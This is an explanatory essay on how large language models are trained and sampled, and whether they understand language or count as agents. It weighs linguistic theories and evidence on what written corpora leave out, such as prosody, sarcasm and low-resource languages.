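# Whether large language models understand language or act as agents: arguments from linguistic theory and training data

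## How language models work and what is being asked about them

A large language model is a neural network that has learned to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers usually then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks, as with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Linguists, philosophers, cognitive scientists and engineers disagree about whether such a system understands language, and about whether it can act in anything like the sense that a person does. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

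Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous terms, including "language model" itself. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), Jurafsky and Martin distinguish two senses: the assistant that converses and acts, and, more technically, any system that assigns probabilities to possible next words. A critic who objects that a model "only predicts text" is using the technical sense, while a user who says that it understood a request means the assistant. A few engineering steps turn the predictor into the assistant, and some of them are relevant to the critic's objection.

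### Tokens and pre-training

Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and replaces every token with a number. The splits depend more on how often sequences of characters occur than on grammar. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of a common method that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", which don't match the word's grammatical parts. English dominates the training text, so English tokens are mostly whole words. Text in other languages is split into smaller pieces. For example, Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in the 12 words of a German title by Einstein.

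The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, then revises that list layer by layer, based on the other tokens in the context. The list for "bat" may start with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The network then produces a score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and described in more detail than its successors, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024). Its 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, determine the scores.

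Pre-training sets those parameters, which start out random. Suppose the training text contains "Elephants don't play chess" (the allusion is to a well-known robotics paper). Given the first three words, an untrained network might rate "purple" the likeliest continuation. The training procedure compares the network's probabilities with the token that really comes next and computes an error, or loss:

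loss = −log P(next token | preceding tokens)

The loss is 6.9 if the network gave "chess" one chance in a thousand, and falls to 0.7 if it gave the word one chance in two. The back-propagation algorithm then works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the loss, and makes that change. The cycle repeats across the whole corpus, the text the model trains on. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the words to be predicted. GPT-3's corpus came to about 300 billion tokens, and recent models train on trillions or tens of trillions.

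Predicting the next word well takes a lot of knowledge. Jurafsky and Martin give the examples "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" and "The square root of 4 is". Completing the first requires knowing that all three are flowers, and completing the second requires arithmetic. A model can also learn prejudice along with grammar if "The professor said that" is followed by "he" often enough in its training text.

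Barandiaran and Almendros say that a very large table of counts could not do the same job, because no amount of text would fill it. Rough arithmetic supports this. A vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ different strings of five tokens, which is around a trillion strings for each token that GPT-3 saw in training. Most of those strings are gibberish, but prompts run to thousands of tokens and nearly every long one is new. A model therefore has to generalise. The internal structure it has developed to do so has to be studied empirically, because it cannot be inferred from the training objective. Keller and Eisenmann use this point against critics who infer from a simple objective that there can be no real cognition. The point applies equally to enthusiasts, since a low loss does not by itself show how the network achieved it.

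### Drawing the next token

To produce text, the software converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token. Write s(w) for the score of token w. The usual formula is

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(v)/T)

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and T is a setting called the temperature. Take the opening "The dog chased the", and pretend that only four tokens are in the running, with invented scores:

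| Next token | Score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 4 | 86.7% | 65.7% | 47.4% |
| ball | 3 | 11.7% | 24.2% | 28.7% |
| postman | 2 | 1.6% | 8.9% | 17.4% |
| theorem | 0 | 0.03% | 1.2% | 6.4% |

To draw a token, the software gives each candidate a share of the range from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, then picks a random number in that range. At temperature 1, "cat" covers 0 to 0.657 and "ball" covers 0.657 to 0.899, so 0.80 selects "ball". The software adds each selected token to the context before the network predicts the next one, so the network now runs on "The dog chased the ball", where "into" might score well. If the draw had selected "cat", "up" might have scored better, as in "up a tree".

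A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, while a high one spreads it towards less likely ones. Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Text Generation*, note that very peaked distributions give repetitive text and very flat ones give incoherent text. Slides from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture show three ways of continuing "The city of Paris is". Always taking the most likely token gives "the capital of France". Drawing from the whole vocabulary gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". Drawing only from the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of 90%, gives a remark about stunning architecture.

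Critics often call language models "stochastic", which fits the step that samples each token using the network's scores. But an operator can remove this randomness by always taking the highest-scoring token, without changing the network. Whether a model understands language must therefore depend on how the network computes the scores.

### Post-training, and the loop that makes an agent

After pre-training alone, a language model continues whatever text it is given. Given "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?", it may well continue with "Charles" and then "Darwin", because answers often follow questions in its training data. It may also continue with more quiz questions. Post-training, in which developers combine three methods, makes the model reliably answer the question.

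Developers first train the model on many thousands of instructions paired with good responses. The procedure still rewards it for predicting the next token, but the text is now an example answer. Next, people judge the model's outputs. A second network typically learns to imitate their judgements, and training then shifts the model towards outputs that this network scores highly. For mathematics and programming, training can also use a program that checks whether the answer is right or the code runs. In the version that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model produces several answers to the same problem, the checker awards +1 or −1, and training makes the better answers more probable.

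The claim that a model "only predicts text" more or less holds for training on examples, but not for training on ratings or checked results. In pre-training, the model's prediction can always be compared with the token that actually came next. When a model writes a new proof and a checker passes it, there was no text to predict. The network still outputs probabilities over tokens, but they no longer estimate how a document continues and are instead shifted towards outputs that earned a reward. It is less clear how much this matters for understanding, because the knowledge may still come almost entirely from pre-training, with post-training making it easier to access. Van Duijn and colleagues consider that an open question.

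The word "text" comes under pressure in a different place. A language agent is a model running in a loop with memory, tools and a task. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call a harness, assembles the prompt, carries out any commands in the output, and puts the results into the next prompt. Ask such an agent to repair a failing program, and the model's first output may be a command to run the tests. The harness runs them and adds the error message to the context. The next output is an edit to a file, the harness makes the edit and runs the tests again, and so on until they pass or the budget runs out. Barandiaran and Almendros list five additions that engineers use, usually in combination, to get from a chatbot to an agent:

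- external memory
- prompts that split a task into steps
- rounds in which the model criticises its own output
- tools such as a browser or a programming console
- several models working together

The memory has to be external because generating text doesn't change the model's parameters. Nothing carries over from one run of the network to the next except what the harness feeds back in. Barandiaran and Almendros compare this to the amnesiac hero of the film *Memento*, who relies on notes and photographs.

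An agent's output is still text, but some of that text deletes files, which changes what the model receives afterwards. This answers part of the objection. But Van Duijn and colleagues add that the feedback arrives mostly as more text, and that it changes the model's parameters only if developers later train on the record. The loop also makes it less clear whether the argument is about the model or the whole system. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, models that had failed to coordinate played reasonably well once a harness added explicit reasoning and checking steps. If that is a capacity, it belongs to the model and harness together, and a conclusion about the model alone may not apply to the whole system.

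### What "understand" may mean

*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the question in two. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities. It covers the agreement between "dogs" and "are" in "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep", and oddities such as "a beautiful five days in New York", where English allows "a" before a plural. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which draws on reasoning, factual knowledge, social understanding and the ability to keep track of a situation.

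The paper bases this split on evidence from the human brain. Brain imaging shows a network of areas that responds when people listen, read or speak, but not when they do arithmetic, follow a logical argument or make sense of computer code. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. Because language and thought are separable in people, it is a mistake to infer that a model thinks well because it uses language well, or that it has nothing to teach about language because it thinks badly. That argument does not depend on how well any particular model performs. The paper's assessment of the models of its day, that they had near-human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence, has become dated more quickly. By 2025, as Keller and Eisenmann note, models were performing at gold-medal level on International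 Mathematical Olympiad problems.

Functional competence still covers several different abilities, and people who agree about one may disagree about another. A finer division has four parts, which we can illustrate with someone at a kitchen door who says, "The kettle's just boiled."

Command of grammar, which corresponds to formal competence, lets a listener recognize that "kettle's" here stands for "kettle has" and does not mark possession. Correct inference means drawing conclusions that follow from the sentence, such as that there is hot water in the kettle. A system could in principle do this by knowing how sentences relate to one another, without ever encountering a kettle. Reference links the words to a particular kettle, whose state makes the remark true or false. Taking part in communication means treating the remark as something a person has done, probably an offer of tea, and responding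 in a way that helps the two people reach an understanding, if necessary by asking "Are you making some?"

A model may understand language in one of these four senses but not in another. A philosopher may accept that a model has the grammar and the inferences but deny that its words are about anything. Another may accept that the words refer, because people have a history of using them, but doubt that the model is communicating with anyone when it produces them. The question "Does it understand?" therefore has no single answer until the speaker says which of the four senses is meant.

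### What "agent" may mean

The weakest sense of "agent" comes from engineering. For van Duijn and colleagues, an agent acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt what it does. A loop that repairs programs fits this definition, and everyone in the dispute can accept that.

A stronger sense of agency requires beliefs and goals. For example, a person takes an umbrella because they believe it will rain and want to stay dry. Functionalists define mental states by the roles they play in linking input, other states and behaviour. They hold that any system whose internal states play the same roles has the same beliefs and goals, whatever it is made of. Barandiaran and Almendros reject this account of agency, but concede that anyone who accepts it will find it hard to deny that language models are agents.

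Their own standard is stricter and comes from the enactive approach, a school of cognitive science that treats mind as the activity of living bodies sustaining themselves in a world. An agent in this sense keeps itself in existence through its actions, and things go well or badly for it as a result. A bacterium swimming towards sugar would qualify, even though it has no language. When a coding agent fails to repair a program, nothing in the agent starts to decay. So a system can meet the engineer's definition of an agent without meeting the enactive one.

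### Two assumptions about language and data

Abeba Birhane and Marek McGann, who belong to the same school, criticize two assumptions that come before any of these definitions. In *Large Models of What?* (2024), they argue that strong claims about what models can do with language rest on these assumptions, which usually go unstated. The first, language completeness, is that a language is a distinct, stable and complete thing whose essential features a model can capture. The second, data completeness, is that the training data contain all of those features.

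Both arguments concern the corpus, so they apply most directly to pre-training, where the corpus is the model's only source of information. Ratings, checked results and tool outputs add information that no recorded text contained, but this may not be the kind the two critics think is missing.

The two assumptions have to come first because, if either fails badly, a model could predict its corpus perfectly and still lack something essential to language. The senses of "understand" come next, starting with grammar, where the evidence is richest. Meaning and inference follow, along with what researchers have found inside the networks, and then reference and conversation. Agency comes last because the enactive and functionalist accounts of it support opposite conclusions, and each relies on an answer to the earlier questions.

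## Is a language a complete thing that can be modelled?

People often speak of English or Italian as an object, something with a size and an edge that a learner can acquire more or less of. This is the picture behind language completeness, the first of the two assumptions that Birhane and McGann reject. Their argument against it has six steps:

1. Strong claims about what models can do with language presuppose that a language is a finished thing whose essential features a model could reproduce.
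2. Language is really an activity, something people do together in speech, sign, writing and gesture.
3. Every act in that activity is partial. It responds to another person or anticipates a response, and it settles only some of what is unsettled between them.
4. Whatever an act leaves unsettled prompts the next one, and people change their words and conventions as they go. The activity therefore never reaches a finished state.
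5. Nothing can be a complete model of something that is never finished.
6. The strong claims therefore rest on a false assumption.

Steps 2 to 4 come from the enactive approach. Critics have more objections to steps 1 and 5, but those depend on what enactivists mean by a partial act.

### Languaging and the partial utterance

Enactivists use the verb "languaging" to stress that language is an activity. Baggio's *Gesturing Language* traces the term to the biologist Humberto Maturana, who used it for a way of living together in which people continually coordinate what they do. Ezequiel Di Paolo, Elena Cuffari and Hanne De Jaegher reworked the idea in *Linguistic Bodies* (2018), a book that Birhane and McGann draw on heavily.

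The same three researchers had published the core of the theory earlier, in *From participatory sense-making to language* (Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher, 2014). The paper begins with the fact that an encounter between two people can take a course that neither wants. For example, two people who meet in a narrow corridor may both step to the same side, then both step back, blocking each other although each only wants to get past. Neither can reliably fix this alone, because the result depends on what the other does at the same moment.

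People get out of such tangles through what the three call social acts, which take more than one person to perform. For example, a mother who holds out a toy hasn't given it until her child takes it. Holding out and taking are partial acts, and each counts as what it is only because of the other. Some utterances work the same way. "I bet you a fiver it rains" becomes a bet only when someone accepts it, for instance by saying "You're on."

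Cuffari and colleagues also describe an encounter in a supermarket queue in which settling one tension creates another. A woman drops half of her shopping, and the man behind her kneels to help. His kneeling becomes help when she lets him do it. Then he recognises her as an old school friend. They greet each other, which deals with the surprise but leaves them doing two things at once. She asks whether he still lives in town. If he looks up and says "Just moved back", they have started to catch up and she can ask why he left, but her oranges are still rolling away. If he chases an orange without replying, her question goes unanswered, and one of them will have to deal with the awkwardness.

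This doesn't yet show that a *language* is unfinished. A chess move also responds to one move and prompts another, and it often solves one problem by creating a new one, but the rules of chess are complete. The enactive argument therefore also needs the claim, in step 4, that people change the rules of a language by using it.

Cuffari and colleagues illustrate that claim with a business card. A Japanese woman offers her card with both hands, and a Western visitor reaches for it with one. She keeps hold of it and looks at his other hand until he uses both. He had seen no difference between taking a card with one hand and with two, but now they are different acts for him. Vocabulary changes in a similar way. Birhane and McGann cite a pre-web estimate of 12,000 new English words a year and a later one of about 10,000 a day, most of them short-lived. The second rate is about 300 times the first,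 so the two estimates can hardly be measuring the same thing, but at either rate no word list is ever final.

Some parts of a language change faster than others, however. Slang may last only a few months, while English speakers have put "the" before the noun for centuries. A description of the slow-changing parts can stay accurate for a long time, even if the language as a whole is never complete.

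### A shared system, or a grammar in the head

The *Course in General Linguistics* (1916), a founding text of modern linguistics based on Ferdinand de Saussure's lectures, separates *langue*, the system of signs that a community shares, from *parole*, what individuals say. Saussure held that the system "is not complete in any speaker" (quoted by Michael Studdert-Kennedy) and that it exists whole only in the community, by a sort of contract. Studdert-Kennedy compares the relation between a language and its speakers to that between a species and its members.

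This sounds close to language completeness, with the complete language located in the community. But Gasparov (2017), in *Lost and not found*, argues that Saussure's own principles imply that a language never stops developing. For Saussure, a sign has no identity apart from its relations to other signs. French uses *mouton* for both the animal and the meat, while English uses "sheep" for the animal and "mutton" for the meat, so *mouton* and "sheep" differ in value even when they refer to the same animal. A change in one sign therefore affects the signs related to it, and only convention keeps any of them stable.

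A Saussurean could accept a model of the language system of one community at one period. The linguist would have to infer that system from what people said or, since speech is often unavailable, from what they wrote. But *parole* contains much besides the system. A model that rates "Paris is the capital of France" above "Lyon is the capital of France" has learned some geography, since both are equally good English. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) therefore concludes that language models capture neither *langue* nor *parole*. They model texts, or the world as people have recorded it in texts. This is a reason to separate a model's linguistic patterns from the rest of what it has learned, but it doesn't show that the model lacks those patterns.

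Noam Chomsky locates language inside the individual. An I-language is the grammar in one speaker's mind, while an E-language is a language taken as something external, such as a set of utterances or the shared property of a community. Chomsky doubts that E-languages are fit objects of science. Grindrod (2024), in *Modelling Language using Large Language Models*, takes three objections from Chomsky's *Knowledge of Language* (1986):

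- E-languages explain nothing, because a full account of speakers' I-languages would already explain why a sentence is well formed or what it means.
- Their boundaries are arbitrary. Some dialects that people call German are very close to dialects of Dutch, and their speakers cannot understand certain other Germans.
- They are further removed than I-languages from the data and from the mechanisms that produce speech.

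Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) apply this outlook to current systems in *Large language models are not about natural language*. They argue that human language is a computational system in the mind that builds hierarchical structures of thought, only some of which people put into words. Language models, in their account, analyse the resulting "flattened" strings of words. They place these models in a tradition that goes back to 1913, when Andrei Markov analysed the sequence of vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. Their argument also relies on claims about how children learn, which belong with the evidence on grammar.

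A model of an I-language would have to work, at some level of description, as a speaker's mind does. Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, consider a more modest use, in which a language model stands in for a theory of the mind that assumes little built-in knowledge of language. Researchers could then test whether such a learner picks up a given pattern from a given corpus. They judge that current models offer "quite limited" help with this.

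Chomskyans and enactivists both reject the idea of a complete external language, but for opposite reasons. Chomsky holds that the real object is in the individual's head and that conversation is one use of it. For Cuffari and colleagues, conversation is part of what language consists of, and their theory does without mental representations. Chomsky also describes the language faculty as developing from an initial to a final state, which gives the individual something like the finished object that enactivists deny. A critic of language models therefore can't simply combine the two objections. If researchers found that a network builds sentence structure as people do, a Chomskyan would have to take that seriously, while an enactivist could regard it as irrelevant.

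### Grindrod's defence of E-languages

Grindrod accepts much of the Chomskyan case against treating a language model as a theory of the human mind, but denies that the mind is the only proper subject of linguistics. Languages have mental and social aspects, as well as an abstract one like that of a mathematical object, and all three deserve study. For instance, sociolinguists study how dialects interact within and between communities, which they couldn't learn from one speaker's grammar.

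This gives Grindrod a reply to each of Chomsky's objections. I-languages do not explain everything about language, because communication and language change also need explaining. Arbitrary boundaries are common in respectable sciences. For example, an economist who studies wages in the North of England has to decide where the North begins. How far a public language is from the data depends on what the data are. Speakers' intuitions about sentences bear first on their own grammars, but a large record of many people's writing bears directly on a public language.

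The case for language models rests on the claims that linguistic conventions belong to groups, exist only if people's usage reflects them, and include conventions of grammar and meaning. A large corpus records the usage of many people, so a network that predicts it well will have picked up some of these conventions, along with much else. Grindrod offers this argument as an initial reason to investigate and leaves the proof to the investigation.

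Grindrod's E-language does not have to be complete. One version the paper considers, from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, treats public language as overlapping conventions that cluster in particular communities, with no sharp boundary around English. A corpus can record such conventions even if they change and differ from place to place. Grindrod can therefore accept most of Birhane and McGann's case against language completeness and still claim that language models are models of a public language.

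### Language as everything said and written

*Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) goes further in the same direction, reviving the views of Witold Mańczak (1924–2016), a Polish linguist who defined language as everything people say and write. Mańczak thought that systems of signs and mental grammars were abstractions that linguists drew from texts and then mistook for the language itself.

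Mańczak holds that the main force in a language is how often people use its elements. Rules are very frequent patterns, exceptions are rare ones, and an error that becomes frequent enough turns into a norm. Latin had *septendecim*, "seven-ten", for 17, but *duodeviginti*, "two-from-twenty", for 18. Almost all the Romance languages dropped the subtractive form and modelled 18 on the more common additive pattern, as in Italian *diciotto*, "ten-and-eight".

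Mańczak also held that linguists must test an analysis by synthesis. Chemists know that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen because they can combine the two to make it, and linguists should likewise be able to rebuild sentences from the parts they propose. Borchmann argues that language models pass this test, which generative grammar never did, and calls a language model "a direct model of textual corpus". Other critics intend this description as a put-down, but Borchmann treats it as a description of success.

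The definition does not easily account for sentences that nobody has yet produced. A new English sentence written today was not part of the totality yesterday, yet it was already possible English. Borchmann replies that frequent patterns serve as templates for new combinations. That seems right, but it means the language consists of patterns that hold beyond the texts, which is closer to Grindrod's conventions than to a totality. Borchmann also concedes that simple counts of word sequences could not connect "Anna likes cats" with "Lily loves dogs", and that progress came when networks learned to represent similarity. Frequency matters a great deal, but counting alone did not produce the success that Borchmann credits to Mańczak.

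The totality of what has been said and written is also incomplete, since people add to it all the time. Birhane and McGann compare language to a river and reject this picture of it as a large and growing heap. Water taken from a river, however much of it there is, is no longer the river. Borchmann admits that training corpora are far from everything said and written, and proposes choosing texts by how widely they circulate. Borchmann also shifts from "said and written" to claiming that language *is* text, which leaves out most speech.

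The accounts imply different answers to what a model could be a model of:

| Account | What a language is | Is it ever finished? | What a model could be a model of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enactive | An activity between people | No | At most, the written traces of the activity |
| Saussure | A system of signs shared by a community | Whole in the community, but always changing | The system at one period, inferred from usage |
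| Chomsky | A grammar in an individual's mind | It reaches a final state in each speaker | That grammar, if the model works as the mind does |
| Grindrod | Among other things, a community's conventions | It need not be | The conventions that a corpus reflects |
| Mańczak, via Borchmann | All that people say and write | No, it keeps growing | The corpus, as a sample of the whole |

### Does anyone need a complete language?

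The educational technologist Stephen Downes rejects step 1 of the argument. In a short response, *Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), he says he knows of nobody who would argue that models are language-complete or data-complete. He seems to take "complete" partly in the computing sense, since he links it to a "Turing-complete rule set", one powerful enough to express any computation. Birhane and McGann mean only that nothing essential is missing. They also call the assumption implicit, so they could be right even if nobody professes it. A better test is whether particular claims about language models could be true if no language is complete.

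If English is not a complete thing, a model could clearly still learn how its verbs agree with their subjects, but it could not have "fully mastered English", or not without a good deal of explanation. Most claims between these extremes could also be true, including some that Birhane and McGann quote as examples of hype. For example, whether a model can "store, combine, and reason about scientific knowledge" doesn't depend on whether English is complete. Neither does whether a model understands language, in any of the four senses of command of grammar, correct inference, reference and taking part in communication.

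People are the clearest counterexample to the idea that understanding a language requires having all of it. If Saussure is right that no speaker has the whole of a language, then everyone who understands English does so without a complete copy. Enactivists would agree, but answer that people can do this because they take part in the activity of language, while a model has only a record of it. That objection is serious, but it is about participation rather than completeness, and it would stand even if English stopped changing.

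### Partial models of unfinished things

Step 5 is true as it stands, since nothing can be a complete model of something unfinished. But scientists rarely want complete models. Grindrod uses an example from the philosopher Michael Weisberg, the Lotka–Volterra equations, which served as a model of fish populations in the Adriatic after the First World War. Write x for the number of prey and y for the number of predators:

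dx/dt = ax − bxy

dy/dt = cxy − dy

In the Lotka-Volterra equations, prey multiply at rate a, and predators catch them at a rate that depends on b and the number of each. The catch adds to the predators in proportion to c, and the predators die off at rate d. The equations leave out the weather, disease and everything about individual fish. Like English, the Adriatic was not a complete thing, but the equations still modelled its fish.

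Whether something is a good model depends on how the modeller interprets it, which Weisberg calls the model's construal. The modeller decides which parts of the model represent which parts of the world, what the model covers, how closely its output must match what really happens, and whether it must produce that output by the same kind of process as in the world. For a language model, the modeller might limit the coverage to the conventions of written English in recent decades. It is much harder to decide which parts of the network represent which conventions, because nobody designs the network piece by piece. Grindrod regards this task as a research programme that has only begun.

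A partial model can be useful even when it works quite differently from the thing it represents. *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics* (2026) argues that a "minimal" model can test claims about what is possible. If a theorist says that no learner could acquire some piece of grammar without innate knowledge of language, one artificial learner that does so refutes the claim as stated. But to explain how people acquire it, a model must take in the same type of input as people, broadly predict their behaviour, and correspond in its internal structure to the mechanisms in the brain.

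Birhane and McGann anticipate a version of this reply, in which engineers start with text as the simple case and add bodies and real-time conversation later. They answer that text without a body is the wrong simple case. For an enactivist, a minimal linguistic exchange looks like an adult playing with a baby who can't yet talk, or even with a pet, because two living creatures are responding to each other, however crudely. On this view, a model of text leaves out the interaction that even the simplest language use involves.

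This objection is stronger than the one in step 5, but it no longer depends on completeness. It depends on which features of language are essential and whether text carries them, and the answer may differ with the purpose. Leaving out gesture does little harm to a study of word order, but it may remove most of the subject from a study of apologies. Birhane and McGann accuse those who credit models with linguistic agency of confusing a model of language with language itself. The charge may be fair, but a model can still represent language without being identical to it.

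### Is a model only a model of its corpus?

The term "large language model" may be misleading. *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language* (Veres, 2021) proposes "corpus model" instead, because it better reflects where the systems come from and what they contain. Part of the argument is that networks trained on both text and code can write working programs, even though programming languages are clearly systems of symbols and rules. The success of neural networks therefore cannot show that human language is not such a system.

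Grindrod replies that a perfect model of a corpus would reproduce its training text word for word, which engineers call overfitting and regard as a failure. To guard against it, they hold back some text, the validation set, and check how well the network predicts it. If the network's predictions improve on the training text but get worse on the validation set, it has begun to memorise. Engineers also use techniques such as weight decay, which discourages very large parameter values and which OpenAI applied to GPT-3. Grindrod therefore disagrees with the writer Ted Chiang, who compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, because a JPEG is better the more closely it matches the original picture, while a language model has to do well on text it has never seen.

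Grindrod suggests that a language has an "ultimate corpus" of all the texts that anyone could produce in it. The training data are a small part of that corpus. The network has to predict the rest, and can do so only by learning the rules and conventions that the training data share with it. Engineers also judge their networks on separate tests. In 2019, for example, researchers found that one of the two training tasks for the language model BERT was lowering its scores on language comprehension tests, so they dropped that task when training its successor, RoBERTa.

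These points refute the claim that a model captures nothing beyond its training text, but they do not show that it captures the language. Engineers usually take the validation set from the same collection as the training text, so a good score shows only that the network can handle more text of that kind. A network trained only on legal contracts might predict new contracts very well but fail to predict what people say when they order coffee. Grindrod includes the necessary condition that the training data be representative, but whether a particular model's data meet it is a separate factual question.

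Italian shows how much a model's training data can differ from the language it is meant to model. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (Nissim, 2026) examines several "Italian" models from 2023 and 2024, which researchers built by further training existing models, mostly from Meta's Llama family. Italian made up about 0.11% of Llama 2's two trillion training tokens, or roughly 2.2 billion. The further training relied heavily on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 English instructions and answers that a model had generated from 175 written by people. GPT-3.5 then translated the set into Italian. Some examples did not work in translation, such as an anagram that works only in English.

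The tests were often translations as well. One English question is "What is your hallux?", with "big toe" among the answers. Both terms translate to *alluce*, the ordinary Italian word for the big toe, so the same word appears in the translated question and in its correct answer. A good score on such a test is weak evidence of ability in Italian.

Nissim asks in what sense these are models of Italian, and calls the product of the whole process, including training for safety and helpfulness, "nobody's language". Newer systems may write much better Italian, but that would not show what they are models of. Nissim suggests developing models for products separately from models for research. The product models could write in an openly artificial style, while the research models would learn from natural text with as little filtering and translation as possible. The Minerva models, trained from scratch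 on 1.14 trillion tokens of Italian and as many of English, were closer to the research kind, at least until their developers added translated and synthetic instructions.

Grindrod's argument also applies to the research kind. Grindrod deliberately sets aside commercial training that makes a chatbot friendlier or steers it away from certain topics. A network that has learned from what Italians wrote can be a partial model of their conventions, even though Italian is unfinished and has no sharp boundary. If an assistant learned its Italian largely from translated and machine-written text, it is much less clear that any community has the conventions the assistant would model.

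## What written text records of language and what it leaves out

The second assumption that Birhane and McGann reject is data completeness, the idea that everything essential to a language is somewhere in the training data. One way to test this idea is to follow a single remark from the room where someone says it to a corpus.

### From a conversation to a corpus

Suppose the petty cash has gone missing from an office. Tom asks Dana whether she still thinks Priya is the thief. Dana glances at the open door, waits a moment and says quietly, "I never said she took it." What she means depends on which word she stresses:

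| Stressed word | What Dana implies |
|---|---|
| I | Somebody else said it |
| never | She flatly denies having said it |
| said | She may have hinted it, or thought it |
| she | Somebody else took it |
| took | Priya borrowed it, or was given it |
| it | Priya took something else |

The tokens are the same in all six cases.

A film of the scene would keep most of the clues, but not what the two of them already know, such as that Tom has accused Priya before. An audio recording would also lose the glance at the door, which suggested that Priya might be within earshot. A transcript would lose the stress, the pause and the lowered voice as well. Birhane and McGann point out that when someone dictates to a chatbot, speech-to-text software similarly passes on the recognised words with some punctuation but drops the cadence, tone and accent.

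If the transcript reaches the web, it may lose more. *HPLT 3.0* (2025) describes a collection of web text whose builders use software to identify each document's language and remove near-duplicates. Removing copies stops a model from memorising pages that appear thousands of times, but it also discards information about how widely a text has circulated, which Borchmann would use to choose texts. The builders restore a little context by labelling the kind of text for 104 of the languages. The tokens do not record why Dana spoke, or that she avoided naming the person she suspects.

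Writers can compensate for some of what text leaves out. Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, mention commas, question marks, italics and emojis as conventions that recover some of the lost prosody (the melody, rhythm and loudness of speech). A novelist can write that Dana glanced at the door. Most web text was never speech, and people who write for strangers put more into words because they know their readers can't hear them. An encyclopedia article therefore loses much less than a conversation does when it becomes part of a corpus.

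### How much of the voice the words predict

Losing the sound matters more because the words only partly determine it. Wolf, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the redundancy between prosody and text*, trained language models to predict the loudness, length and pitch of each word as read by the narrator of an English audiobook, and any pause after it. The text helped predict every feature but did not fully determine any of them. The whole sentence gave more than twice as much information as the word alone about how much a word stands out from the three before it.

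Regev, Ohams and colleagues (2025), in *The time scale of redundancy between prosody and linguistic context*, found that predicting a word's prosody takes three to eight of the words before it but only one or two of the words after it. They suggest that prosody helps listeners whose memory of the earlier words is fading. If so, prosody may be less useful to a model that still has the whole passage in its context.

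The most direct measurements come from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*. They used audiobooks in which software had sorted every word into three levels of emphasis, based on its pitch, loudness and length in the recording. They then tested how well different systems could predict the level:

| Method | Words given the right level |
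|---|---|
| Always guess the lowest level | 48.0% |
| Guess the level that the word usually has | 62.0% |
| Best text model | 68.8% |
| Best speech model, which hears the recording | 84.7% |
| Run the labelling software again | 91.4% |

Larger text models hardly did better. In one family of models, going from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters raised the score by one percentage point. The text itself seems to limit the score, because two people who read the same passage aloud gave a word the same level only 63.8% of the time. In a small sample of such pairs, one text model matched each reader slightly more often than the readers matched each other, so it had probably learned what their readings had in common. A speech model given one reader's recording agreed with that reader on 80.3% of words and with the other reader on 65.8%.

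The speech models had an advantage because the labels came from the same recordings. But audiobooks are probably an easy case for the text models, because a narrator has to work out the emphasis from the page, as a text model does. Dana chooses her emphasis according to what she wants Tom to believe.

Yadavalli and colleagues asked what the sound tells a listener that the words do not. They measured information as a reduction in uncertainty:

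information = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Y is what the listener wants to know, such as whether a remark is sarcastic. X is either the text or the audio, and H is the uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question with even odds has an uncertainty of one bit. In 690 remarks from television comedies, half of them sarcastic, the audio removed about 0.22 bits of that uncertainty and the text only about 0.02. In podcast speech, the audio carried more than ten times as much information about emotion as the text. It carried only 2.4 times as much information about whether a sentence was a question, even after the researchers removed the punctuation, because English word order often marks a question.

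These ratios apply to single sentences, and the text models were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Longer context and stronger models would probably narrow the gap between text and audio. For example, nobody can tell from the words alone whether "I really love this place!" is sarcastic, but a reader who knows that the speaker has just found a hair in the soup can make a good guess. The audio also left more than three quarters of the uncertainty about sarcasm unresolved.

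### Languages with little or no text

These measurements are all for English, which has more recorded text than any other language. *ABAQUS* (Massoud and Ahmadi, 2026) indexes the resources available for 8,168 languages. Only 22.5% of them appear in any of nine large multilingual corpora. While 29.0% are reportedly covered by at least one of eleven models, only 2.6%, or 210 languages, appear in any of nine multilingual benchmarks. These benchmarks therefore can't be used to check the claimed coverage for roughly ten in eleven of the languages that models reportedly cover. The index lists no resources for 3,609 languages, not even a grammar or a dictionary.

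A language can also be in a corpus without having much text there. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) puts the Somali part of an earlier HPLT release at about 505 million tokens and finds that 17.3% of it was exact duplicates even after cleaning. GPT-3's training corpus was about 600 times as large. For many smaller languages, the text is also very narrow. *ConLID* (2025) describes a large dataset for training language-identification software in which the text for most languages comes wholly or partly from the Bible. A model that learned a language only from a Bible translation might learn the words for sheep and kings but not for a bus timetable, and its training text would show only how translators write the language.

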